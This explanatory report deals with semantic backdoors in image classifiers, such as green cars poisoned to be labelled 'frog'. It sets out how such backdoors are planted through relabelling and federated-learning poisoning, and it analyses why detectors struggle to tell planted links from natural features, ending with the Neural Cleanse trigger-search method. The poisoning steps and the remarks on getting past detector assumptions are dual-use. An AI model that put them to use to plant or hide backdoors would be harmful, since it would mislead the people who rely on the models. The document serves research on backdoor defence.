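# Detecting semantic backdoors: telling planted correlations from genuine features

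## What a semantic backdoor is

A semantic backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input has some natural attribute. For example, a model might recognise cars of every colour except green, and give green cars a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to add a sticker or a pattern of odd pixels to the picture, so anyone's photo of a green car can set off the backdoor, even if they don't know it exists. The backdoor is hard to find because a trained model contains many links between attributes and labels, most of them harmless or useful, and the planted link is of the same kind.

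### Image classifiers and the green cars

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and choose one label from a fixed list. The standard example uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, and the test set has the other 10,000.

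The classifier is a neural network that takes each image as a list of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of 1,024 pixels. It processes these numbers layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. It then applies a simple non-linear function to each number in Wx + b, often max(0, z), which turns a negative number z into zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and an image's representation in a hidden layer is the vector of activations it produces there. The last layer outputs a class score for each of the ten labels, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score.

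Training adjusts the weights over many passes through the training images until the scores agree well with the labels. Nobody specifies which attributes the network should use, so if a colour or a background helps predict the labels, the weights can come to depend on it. An attacker who controls some of the labels can therefore choose which label a colour predicts.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes a semantic backdoor that makes an image classifier label green cars as birds. The classifier was trained by federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. The attacker controlled one participant. Of 30 pictures of green cars found in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the attacker trained on 27 with the label "bird" and kept three for testing. The attacker then scaled up the participant's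 contribution so that it survived the averaging. After a single such contribution, the backdoor's success rate in the joint model rose at once to almost 100%, then declined gradually as honest participants continued to train.

In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) moved the attack to ordinary training and changed the wrong answer from "bird" to "frog". They changed the label of every training image that had the chosen feature, then trained a network on the result. Their version is the example from here on.

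Changing those labels is poisoning, which means planting behaviour in a model through its training data. The trigger is the green colour of a car. "Frog" is the target class, the answer that the attacker wants, and "car" is the victim class, the true class of the pictures that the model gets wrong. Many frogs are green, and a sound classifier may well use green as evidence for "frog". According to Sun and colleagues, the attack makes neurons which respond to "green" and to "wheels" together push the answer towards "frog" when they should push it towards "car".

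Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that it assigns to the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the second as Pr[f(T(x; τ)) = y_tgt], where f is the model, y_tgt the target label and T an operation that applies the trigger τ to a test image x. If the trigger is a sticker, the experimenter can paste it on every test image and count how many the model assigns to the target class. A semantic backdoor has no such operation, because nobody can turn a photograph of a ship into one of a green car without editing it, so the experimenter has to find pictures that already have the attribute.

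Few test images contain a given semantic trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of their three held-out cars. *PRECAD* (2021), a paper on private and robust federated learning, used another of their triggers, cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. It had 12 such images for training and four for testing, which it also expanded to 1,000 by rotation and cropping. Rotating and cropping add no new cars, so a 100% success rate on 1,000 versions of three cars is weaker evidence than the same rate for a sticker tested on thousands of different photographs.

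When a detector examines finished models, its true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. (Some detectors examine training examples or single inputs, and then the rates count those.) Both rates are coarse when the detector is tested on few models. Sun and colleagues tested their detector, SODA, on 14 backdoored and seven clean networks, so a single false alarm would have meant a false positive rate of 14%. The false positive rate also matters more when backdoors are rarer. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, a detector that catches every backdoored model but has a false positive rate of 5% still produces about five false alarms for each backdoored model it catches.

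### Two definitions

Sun and colleagues begin with a general description of backdoor attacks. The attacker has a target label t, a key k from a set of possible keys K, and a function G that produces backdoor instances from the key, meaning inputs that should set off the backdoor. The attack succeeds if the network N gives the target label to those inputs with high probability, that is, if Pr(N(i_b) = t) is high for i_b ∈ G(k). In a sticker attack, k is the sticker and G pastes it onto pictures. A semantic backdoor attack is one that meets two further conditions:

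1. K ⊂ F, where F stands for the natural features of the input space.
2. G does not modify the input instance.

In the green car example, k is the feature "green car", and G selects the pictures that show a green car without changing any pixels. The first condition rules out a checkerboard patch, and the second rules out a natural-looking attribute that somebody has edited into the picture. The attacker in this scheme only needs to be able to change the labels of some training images. She has no access to the model and doesn't know its architecture.

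In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) define the attack differently. The attacker replaces the benign training set D with D_p = D ∪ B, where B is a set of extra images that all have the label t. These images can come from any distribution, preferably one with little or no overlap with the task's own, so class t expands to include something unrelated. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they picked a class at random and added to it a whole superclass from CIFAR-100, a related dataset whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses. One superclass is "fish", which covers aquarium fish, flatfish, rays, sharks and trout. If "fish" had been added to "truck", the model would have learned to classify sharks as trucks. Each superclass has 2,500 training images, so this attack plants far more images than one that uses 30 green cars.

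The assumed attacker also differs. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who tampers with labels in data that others will use. Berta and colleagues assume that the model's creator plants the backdoor on purpose. They argue that outsiders could hardly plant this kind of backdoor by publishing poisoned data, because the extra images are so obviously unrelated to the class.

Neither paper's account fully fits the other's main example. Green cars are rare in CIFAR-10 but belong to it, and the attack of Sun and colleagues relabels images already in D instead of adding images from outside. Berta and colleagues still list green cars among semantic triggers when they review earlier work, so their usage is looser than their formula. The shark among the trucks meets both of Sun and colleagues' conditions, because "being a fish" is a natural feature and nobody edits the fish. But they later narrow the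 detection problem to backdoors with a victim class and a target class, which excludes the shark because it has no true class in CIFAR-10 to be the victim.

The backdoored model is clearly wrong about the green car, which has a correct label, but the shark has none, so even a clean classifier must mislabel it. The sign of a backdoor is how consistently the model labels the shark "truck". In the experiments of Berta and colleagues, poisoned models assigned the planted images to the poisoned class nearly as often as they assigned ordinary images to their correct classes, while clean models assigned the planted images to that class only at about the rate of chance. Many of the poisoned models also tended to put unfamiliar images in general into the poisoned class, including kinds that the attacker had never added.

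Both usages come from an older, broader one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called a backdoor semantic if it works on unmodified digital inputs. The attacker can choose a feature that occurs naturally, such as a car's colour, or one that cannot occur without her, such as a special hat or pair of glasses that only she owns. In their example, a car's road-sign reader mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. The attacker does not have to alter any billboards, because every car that runs the model already has the fault.

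### Sunglasses, umbrellas, haircuts and hats

Several well-known attacks lie near the border. The table sorts them by the two definitions, with the green cars and the fish for comparison.

| Trigger | Natural feature, input not modified | Class extended with outside images |
|---|---|---|
| Green cars relabelled "frog" | Yes | Not by the formula |
| Fish added to "truck" | Yes, but without a victim class | Yes |
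| Sunglasses that a person wears | Yes by the wording | As a special case |
| Sunglasses that an image editor adds | No | No |
| Two familiar objects, spliced together | No | As a special case |
| Two familiar objects in one real photograph | Yes | As a special case |
| A hairstyle edited into a face | No | No |
| A hat pasted on correctly labelled cats | No | No |

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) used real sunglasses and reading glasses as triggers for face recognition systems. When the attacker wears either pair in front of the camera, the system identifies her as someone else. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) collected 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers with seven physical objects as triggers. The attacks could be highly successful if the attacker configured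 them carefully, and four leading defences, all designed for digital triggers, were ineffective.

Sun and colleagues class spectacles as a physical backdoor and describe the object as something the attacker imposes on a normal input, even though sunglasses are a natural feature and nobody touches the image file, which seems to meet their two conditions for a semantic backdoor. Whether sunglasses count as a semantic trigger depends on whether "the input" means the file or the scene in front of the camera. Berta and colleagues say that one could read a physical backdoor as a special semantic one. For a defender, it is probably more useful to ask whether the object appears without the attacker's help. Sunglasses often do, and a clean dataset may already contain them, whereas a one-of-a-kind hat will not be in anybody's test set. Wenger and colleagues later searched large image collections for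 objects already present that could serve as triggers.

Recent papers often use the word even more loosely. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes a "semantics-aware" attack on federated learning in which an image editor that follows written instructions adds black sunglasses to a person's face. The result looks natural, but G has modified the input, so the attack fails the second condition. Abbasi and colleagues likewise count accessories such as glasses among semantic triggers. A claim that a defence stops "semantic" backdoors, or fails to, therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack was tested.

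The umbrella example comes from *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020), where the trigger is a combination of two familiar things. One model detects a traffic light when a person holds an umbrella overhead, and another identifies a picture of persons A and B together as person C. Sun and colleagues distinguish this attack from their own because the attacker has to manipulate training images. That is true of four of the seven tasks, in which a program cut up images or texts of two classes and joined the pieces. The three object-detection tasks needed no image manipulation because their datasets already contained enough photographs with both objects, which Lin and colleagues used as the poisoned examples. The largest of these three attacks by number of triggers used 836 such photographs alongside 115,532 ordinary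 images. All three meet both conditions for a semantic backdoor, as the green-car attack does.

The spliced images also show why the second condition matters. When Lin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on spliced pictures without further precautions, it often learned to associate the straight seam between the two halves with the target class and ignored what the halves showed. A backdoor scanner could then reconstruct the seam. They prevented this by adding correctly labelled spliced pictures to every class, so that a seam no longer predicted any particular class. An attacker who only selects unaltered pictures avoids this problem, because there is no editing that may leave a trace for a detector to find.

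However, it does leave a wrong label, and anyone who looks through the training set can see that a green car is labeled as a frog. Attacks with edited attributes avoid this. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) took face pictures of one person, the target, and used an editing program to give 80% of them a tall purple hairstyle. The labels stayed correct. At test time the attacker edits the same hairstyle into a picture of somebody else, and the model identifies that person as the target. With ResNet-18, a common architecture, this worked for 80.6% of the edited pictures on a set of 20 identities. A person could really have the trigger attribute, but the attack fails the second condition both in training and in use, because the attacker edits the attribute into the image each time. It does not fit Berta and colleagues'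 scheme either, since they contrast their attack with changes that one can apply to arbitrary inputs.

*Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that generates whole faces with very wide smiles or an unusually young look, so that a detector of fake faces accepts them as real. There is no original photograph for G to modify. Han and colleagues distinguish their attack, which produces images with a feature, from earlier semantic attacks, which select them. Sun and colleagues would make the same distinction.

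Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the label "cat". The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. By either definition this is an ordinary backdoor with a natural-looking trigger, because somebody pasted the hats. If the cats had been wearing hats when they were photographed, the model would have learned much the same link without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found a real case of such a natural link in ImageNet, where adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model answer "tennis ball" although nobody tampered with the data. They remark that this would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions. It does not count as one in this report, which uses "backdoor"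 only for something that somebody planted. The model's behaviour looks the same whether the link was planted or occurred naturally, so the distinction depends on how the link got there.

### Why clean accuracy hardly changes

An attacker wants the poisoned model to pass ordinary tests, and using a rare attribute as the trigger nearly guarantees that it will, partly because so few test images have the attribute. By *PRECAD*'s count, the CIFAR-10 test set contains four cars in front of striped walls. A model that gets all four wrong loses 0.04 of a percentage point of accuracy on the 10,000 test images. Poisoning a rare attribute also disturbs training very little. Even if all 30 green cars are in the training set, they make up 0.6% of its 5,000 automobiles, and the network still learns what a car looks like from the other 99.4%.

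The other part concerns overlap between the trigger and correctly labelled data. If many cars in the training data were green and labelled "car", they would contradict the planted rule, and the network could fit one set of labels only at the expense of the other. Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged their data so that only the attacker had green cars. They report that the attack still works if honest participants have similar images, but that the backdoor doesn't last as long. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, and they suspect this was because green cars are closer to the honest participants' data. Zhu and colleagues likewise advise choosing a hairstyle that rarely appears in the dataset, because correctly labelled images of people with that hairstyle will counteract the trigger.

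Han and colleagues varied the overlap between planted and ordinary smiles. They measured a smile by the share of the face that the mouth covered, and most ordinary faces in their data fell between 0 and 0.025. As they widened the planted smiles beyond that range, the attack succeeded more often and accuracy on ordinary faces also improved. Their attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time with less than 3% of the training data poisoned, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2%. So, at least over the range they tried, an attacker need not give up accuracy on ordinary faces to make the attack succeed more often.

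The green-car network of Sun and colleagues had an attack success rate of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.85, against 0.88 for the same architecture trained on correct labels. In a larger network, accuracy fell by two points. The three-point drop amounts to 300 test images, ten times the number of green cars that Bagdasaryan and colleagues found, so misread green cars cannot explain it. The cause may be chance differences between training runs, or the false labels may have made the network worse at classifying other cars and frogs, but the reported averages do not show which.

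This makes little difference to a defender, because 0.85 is an unremarkable score and someone who receives only the finished model has no clean counterpart to compare it with. Having trustworthy images may not help either. Sun and colleagues allow their defender a clean set of 5% of the training data but don't assume that it contains the trigger. A random 5% of CIFAR-10's training images would contain, on average, one or two green cars.

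## When a link between an attribute and a label is spurious

A correlation between an attribute and a label is spurious if it holds in the training data but the attribute is not a valid reason to assign the label in the intended task. An attribute that is a valid reason is a genuine feature. For example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier can score well by relying on the grass and then fail on a cow on a beach. The grass and the cow's shape both predict the label, and nothing in the training data shows that only the shape is a genuine feature.

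A model that relies on a spurious correlation has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data of a different kind. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons in simple drawings. Every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new drawings with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer correlated with shape. At least three features could separate the stars from the moons in the training drawings, namely shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect the network to use shape, but the drawings don't indicate that shape is the intended feature.

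The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) builds this dependence on the task into its definition. The task determines which input features belong to a set F_relevant, and any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set is spurious, even a perfect one. Some of these correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, appear near water more often than landbirds do. Others exist only in a dataset, as when every waterbird picture in it has a photographer's signature. These usually come from careless collection, but an attacker who poisons the data creates one on purpose.

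### Confounders and interventions

To explain what is wrong with relying on water, we have to describe what causes what. A structural causal model does this with a list of variables and a function for each, x_i = f_i(pa_i, ε_i), which computes the variable from its direct causes pa_i and a random disturbance ε_i. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph, and the arrows may not form a loop.

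Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds that is simple enough to draw. They pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land and usually matched the background to the bird. The graph has three variables:

background ← kind of bird → label

The kind of bird is a confounder here, meaning a variable that causes two others. It makes background and label correlate even though neither affects the other. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), a later paper using the same data, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

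If 56 birds are 5% of the waterbirds, there are about 1,120 waterbirds and 3,675 landbirds. Roughly 1,064 waterbirds and 184 landbirds then have water behind them, so P(waterbird | water), the share of waterbirds among the pictures with water, is about 85%. If someone replaces every background with water, that intervention is written do(water). It replaces the function that chose the background with the constant "water" and leaves all the other functions unchanged. The birds stay the same, so P(waterbird | do(water)) is the share of waterbirds in the whole dataset, about 23%. Confounding accounts for the whole gap between 85% and 23%.

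Often nobody can collect the data again with a forced background. If the data include the confounder z, and there are no other confounders, one can calculate the effect of an attribute a on a label y without doing so:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

For the birds this gives 1 × 0.23 + 0 × 0.77 = 0.23, as before. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) use the same formula, which statisticians call back-door adjustment, in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*. In their terms, a back-door path runs from the background through the kind of bird to the label. The name is unrelated to attacks on models.

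Another test is to change the input of a trained model, for example by pasting water behind a landbird, and check whether the answer changes. Changing the background never changes the correct label, but it changes the answer of a model that has learned the shortcut. With standard training, the network of Sagawa and colleagues classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The "causal effect" of an attribute can therefore mean its effect on the label or on the model's output, and for a spurious attribute the two differ.

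### Planted links, accidental shortcuts and genuine features

The poisoned green-car data have a different graph from the waterbirds. The attacker looked at the colour of each car and wrote "frog" if it was green, so colour is a direct cause of the recorded label:

colour → recorded label ← object

If somebody had painted a red car green before the attacker got to it, its label would have changed.

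*Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell sea turtles from tortoises. Most pictures of sea turtles have a blue background, but a marine biologist would go by genuine features such as the feet or the shell. Liu and colleagues treat the pixels as the cause of the label, because a human annotator looks at the picture and then decides. On that reading, a causal arrow runs from the feet to the label, much as one runs from the colour of a car to the false label "frog".

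| Link | Example | Does changing the attribute alone change the recorded label? | Is it a valid ground in the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental shortcut | Water behind a waterbird | No | No |
| Planted link | Green car relabelled "frog" | Yes | No |
| Genuine feature | A turtle's feet | Yes, if the annotator goes by the feet | Yes |

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. The planted link is causal, so it would pass as genuine. For example, *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on the memories that AI agents keep of earlier tasks, confirms a correlation as spurious only if it disappears when the experimenter holds a suspected common cause constant. In the poisoned data, looking only at cars holds the object constant. Every green car is still labeled "frog" and every other car "car", so the correlation remains and the test would not confirm it as spurious.

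The test correctly shows that colour influences the recorded label. But the defender wants to know whether colour influences the correct label, and it doesn't, because a car is still a car whatever its colour. A causal definition therefore classifies planted links as spurious only if "label" means the correct label, and the dataset contains only the recorded one.

### Disputes over the definition

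Even with correct labels, the causal definition is stricter than most researchers want. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon causes both, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness.

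Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 (4%) described spuriousness in causal terms. Of all the papers, 44% called a correlation spurious because it doesn't generalise to new data, 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, 28% because it does harm, and 18% because a human wouldn't use it. Some papers gave several reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the developer intends, and is rarely a property of the data.

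More recent papers have not settled on a definition. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. It lists interpretations based on generalisation, causal structure and robustness to adversarial changes, then proposes its own definition.

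The rule that green cars are frogs is spurious by most of these criteria, but it may not be by the generalisation criterion. If the test images come from the same poisoned collection as the training images, the green cars among them are also labelled "frog", so the rule generalises perfectly.

The ordinary link between green and frogs is harder to judge. Green is fair evidence for "frog" in a blurred picture of something small in a pond, but poor evidence if the object has wheels. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a paper on models that analyse program code, attributes the fault to the model's abnormal reliance on a feature rather than to the feature itself. Even a justified feature can become a problem if the model relies on it far more than the rest of the evidence supports. This account seems right for colour, but it requires a standard of normal reliance, and the paper acknowledges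 that the boundary is not always clear in practice.

Most causal accounts trace a spurious correlation to a common cause, but a common effect can also produce one. Rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but if the lawn is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler must have been on. Qin and colleagues dispute the usual causal graph and argue that the learned representation is a common effect of the label and the spurious feature, because training forms it from both. They trained a network on coloured digits in which 90% of the zeros were red and 90% of the ones green, and its accuracy fell sharply on digits without that bias. This shows that the network relied on colour, but that would also be expected if the correlation came from a common cause. Whichever account is right, they correctly warn that the graph determines which variables to adjust for, and that adjusting for the wrong one can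 introduce bias.

### The argument that no detector can do without assumptions

Khaddaj and colleagues, who pasted the hats on the cats, draw a general conclusion about detection. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A trigger is a feature.
2. Features that occur naturally, including rare ones, can act as triggers.
3. Therefore, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no detector can separate triggers from natural features.

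The opening premise is true almost by definition. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function that gives 1 for inputs that have some property and 0 for the rest. "Has cat ears", "contains a red square" and "shows a green car" are all features. A semantic trigger would count as a feature even under a narrower definition that covered only natural features, because it is a natural attribute by definition. One could object that the broad definition makes almost anything a feature, but narrowing it in this way might exclude red squares and would still include semantic triggers.

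As examples of natural features that act as triggers, they give the tennis ball in ImageNet and cite earlier work on deer antlers in CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to a picture of something else made models more likely to answer "deer". These cases are less alarming than they sound, because antlers are a genuine feature of deer and the tennis ball is the object its class is named after. A picture of a dog with a tennis ball does contain a tennis ball, so the answer "tennis ball" counts as wrong only because ImageNet gives each picture a single label. The argument requires only that adding an attribute can push a model towards a class, whether the attribute is a planted trigger or a genuine feature, so it doesn't depend on these links being faults.

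Other work suggests that such cases are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most injected backdoors in models that nobody had poisoned. *EX-RAY* (2021) examined the models from one round of TrojAI, a backdoor-scanning competition. Up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from injected ones, which caused many false alarms. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still lists natural vulnerabilities in clean models as a primary concern because they cause false alarms.

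A detector's output depends only on its input, so if a poisoned dataset and an innocent one could be identical, the detector must treat them alike and will be wrong about one. Khaddaj and colleagues support this possibility with examples but do not prove it. Somebody could probably spot their pasted hats, although they suggest that better editing would remove the traces. An attacker who only selects unaltered photographs leaves no such traces.

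Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on backdoor detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector has all N training examples and the exact clean distribution P_0, but doesn't know the attack. It must decide whether an attacker replaced some of the examples with draws from another distribution P_b. The two distributions may be any pair whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. (This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.) If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is a pair on which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number is finite, N must grow roughly with its square root. For images in the format of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training examples, the detector would need at least 10^3697 examples when β =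 0.001 and the error rate is 10%.

The number is so large because the detector has to work against any attack on any distribution. If clean examples are spread thinly over a huge range, an attacker can draw their own examples from a small secret part of it, and no sample of realistic size will look odd. Real photographs and attackers are more limited, and Pichler and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out detection in specific scenarios.

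So detectors can work, but each one needs some assumption to hold. Khaddaj and colleagues find four in earlier defences:

- poisoned and clean examples are separable in the network's representations;
- the trigger has a certain size or shape;
- training on the poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones;
- the clean data contain enough strong features, each in more examples than the attacker can alter.

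An attacker who knows which of these assumptions a defender relies on can try to violate it. Real datasets often violate the last one even without an attacker, because many useful features are rare. Khaddaj and colleagues also assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and they base a detection algorithm on that assumption.

### One table, two histories

The green cars show how little the data themselves may reveal. Suppose that a training set has 5,000 pictures of cars, 30 of them green, and 5,000 pictures of frogs, 2,000 of them green. (The last figure is invented.) A defender who receives the set counts the labels:

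| What the picture shows | Labelled "car" | Labelled "frog" |
|---|---|---|
| Green car | 0 | 30 |
| Car of another colour | 4,970 | 0 |
| Green frog | 0 | 2,000 |
| Frog of another colour | 0 | 3,000 |

Suppose a dataset of cars and frogs contains 30 green cars, all labelled "frog". An attacker could have produced this by changing those 30 labels in correctly labelled data. It could also have happened without an attack, if a tired labeller sorting small thumbnails called everything green a frog. The green frogs would still be labelled correctly, so the labeller's only mistakes would be the same 30 cars.

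With correct labels, 2,000 of the 2,030 green pictures (98.5%) would be labeled "frog". Here all of them are, so a defender who checks one attribute at a time would see almost no difference. But P("frog" | green car) has gone from 0 to 1.

Intervening on the labelling doesn't distinguish the two worlds either. If somebody had painted every object green beforehand, an honest labeller would still have called half of them frogs, while the attacker and the tired labeller would both have called all of them frogs. Inspecting the trained model doesn't help, because training uses only the pictures and their labels, which are the same in both worlds.

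Bayes' rule says how far the table should move the defender:

P(attack | table) / P(accident | table) = [P(table | attack) / P(table | accident)] × [P(attack) / P(accident)]

If the attacker and the labeller were equally likely to produce this table, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the defender learns nothing from the table. A defender who thought beforehand that such accidents were nine times as common as attacks should still put the chance of an attack at 10%.

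In practice the first ratio is probably not 1. A tired labeller would miss some green cars and mislabel a few blue ones, so an error that affects every green car and nothing else suggests an attack. But this inference relies on knowledge of how labellers usually err, which is not in the table, and an attacker with the same knowledge could add a few random mistakes.

The labels could even be correct in some settings. A toy shop that sorts its stock by brand might sell toy frogs of all colours, and one green car, under the brand name Frog.

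### What would break the tie

A backdoor differs from a link that a labeller introduced by accident because the attacker meant to plant it. To establish that intent, a defender needs evidence about people, such as a log of who changed which labels and when. Even a deliberately planted link may not be malicious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that developers deliberately train such links into models as watermarks, to prove ownership.

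The green car gets the wrong label whether or not someone planted the link, but intent affects what the defender does next. *EX-RAY* argues that natural backdoors are inevitable, that nobody should blame a model's makers for them, and that users can work with such models if they take precautions. A person who planted the link, however, knows the trigger and may have tampered with other data as well.

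A different question is whether the link fits the task's specification. If the task is to name the object in the picture, a green car labelled "frog" is an error and the link is spurious, but if the task is to sort toys by brand, the link is genuine. To answer this question, the defender needs outside information, either a list of correct labels or a list of relevant features. Correct labels are not always enough. The cats in hats were all labelled correctly, so the defender would also need to know that hats are no reason to answer "cat". Geirhos and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a list in full, because the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people use machine learning for it.

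A specification also doesn't show who made the error. In Waterbirds, for example, three landbird species are mislabeled as waterbirds, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). Ornithology is enough to show that the labels are wrong, but people infer from the dataset's history that the error was accidental.

Some automatic methods leave the same judgement to a person. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a way to recover a spurious factor from the changes that further training makes to a model's weights. The method's mathematical guarantee becomes vacuous when the correlation is natural. In that case, the paper advises users to inspect the leading candidates and use their knowledge of the domain to decide which to remove.

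A trusted clean set contains examples whose labels the defender knows are right. A green car labelled "car" would directly contradict the planted rule, but a small set may not include one. Keeping attackers away from the set is also not enough to make it trustworthy. If a tired labeller mislabelled the training data and also labelled the clean set, both will contain the same error, and comparing them won't reveal it.

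More clean data wouldn't get round the theorem of Pichler and colleagues, which already assumes that the detector has complete knowledge of the clean distribution. But the bound doesn't apply if clean and poisoned examples never overlap (β = 0), as with the green cars. With honest labels, a picture of a green car is never labelled "frog", so a detector that knew the clean distribution would flag the first one it saw. That knowledge includes the right label for every picture, which is again the task's specification. The false label could also still be the tired labeller's mistake. The exception doesn't cover the cats in hats, because a clean dataset could contain them.

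Finally, the defender may know which source each picture came from. If green cars are labelled "frogs" in one contributor's data and "cars" in everyone else's, the link depends on the contributor and is suspect. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this idea in a simplified linear setting. In the paper, γ measures how much the average value of the spurious attributes, given the genuine ones, varies between sources. If γ = 0, it can be impossible to identify the genuine features even with unlimited data. A few sources that differ can therefore be more useful than many that are alike. Even when the sources differ enough, the paper shows that no efficient algorithm can solve some cases, provided that a related problem is as hard as the paper assumes.

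More variety may not be enough outside this setting. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that unrecorded causes can keep shifting the relation between inputs and labels even in large and diverse datasets. An attacker can also prevent a useful comparison between sources by changing the labels after the sources are merged, so that the false rule holds in all of them. The defender also has nothing to compare if only the attacker has green cars, as in the federated experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

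## Searching for small triggers and outlying training examples

Most early defences rely on one of two assumptions from Khaddaj and colleagues' list, either that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples are separable from clean ones in the network's representations. Both assumptions usually hold when the trigger is a sticker, but either can fail when it is the colour of a car.

### Reconstructing the smallest trigger

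Changing a few pixels is enough to make a model with a sticker backdoor label any picture "frog", while a clean model needs a much larger change. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses this difference to detect backdoors. The defender has the finished model and some correctly labelled images, but doesn't know the trigger.

The method describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives the new colours, and a mask m, which says how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Applied to an image x, they produce

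x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label y, an optimiser then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. The loss is low when the model f assigns x′ to y. The size |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The optimiser adjusts λ so that the trigger it finds sends more than 99% of the images to y.

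A model with ten labels yields ten masks, and the defender checks whether one is abnormally small. If their sizes are 16, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, the median is 100 and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives 14.8, an estimate of the standard deviation that one extreme value can hardly distort. The smallest mask is 84 below the median, so its anomaly index is 84 / 14.8, or about 5.7. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

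All six backdoored models tested, with triggers that covered about 1% or 7% of the image, had an index above 3, while their six clean counterparts were below 2. In one backdoored model, which recognised 1,283 faces, the method also flagged 23 labels that the backdoor did not target.

Larger triggers were harder to find. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the target label's mask no longer stood out once the attacker's white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit depends on how much an image must change for the model to assign it a label without a backdoor. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for the faces.

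A green-car trigger probably exceeds such limits, because turning a red car green means recolouring most of its bodywork. But the optimiser doesn't have to find the attacker's own trigger. In two of the six models, it found triggers that set off the same backdoor but were in different places and less than a fifth the size of the originals. It could in principle find a small patch that has the same effect as a green car, but such a patch may not exist.

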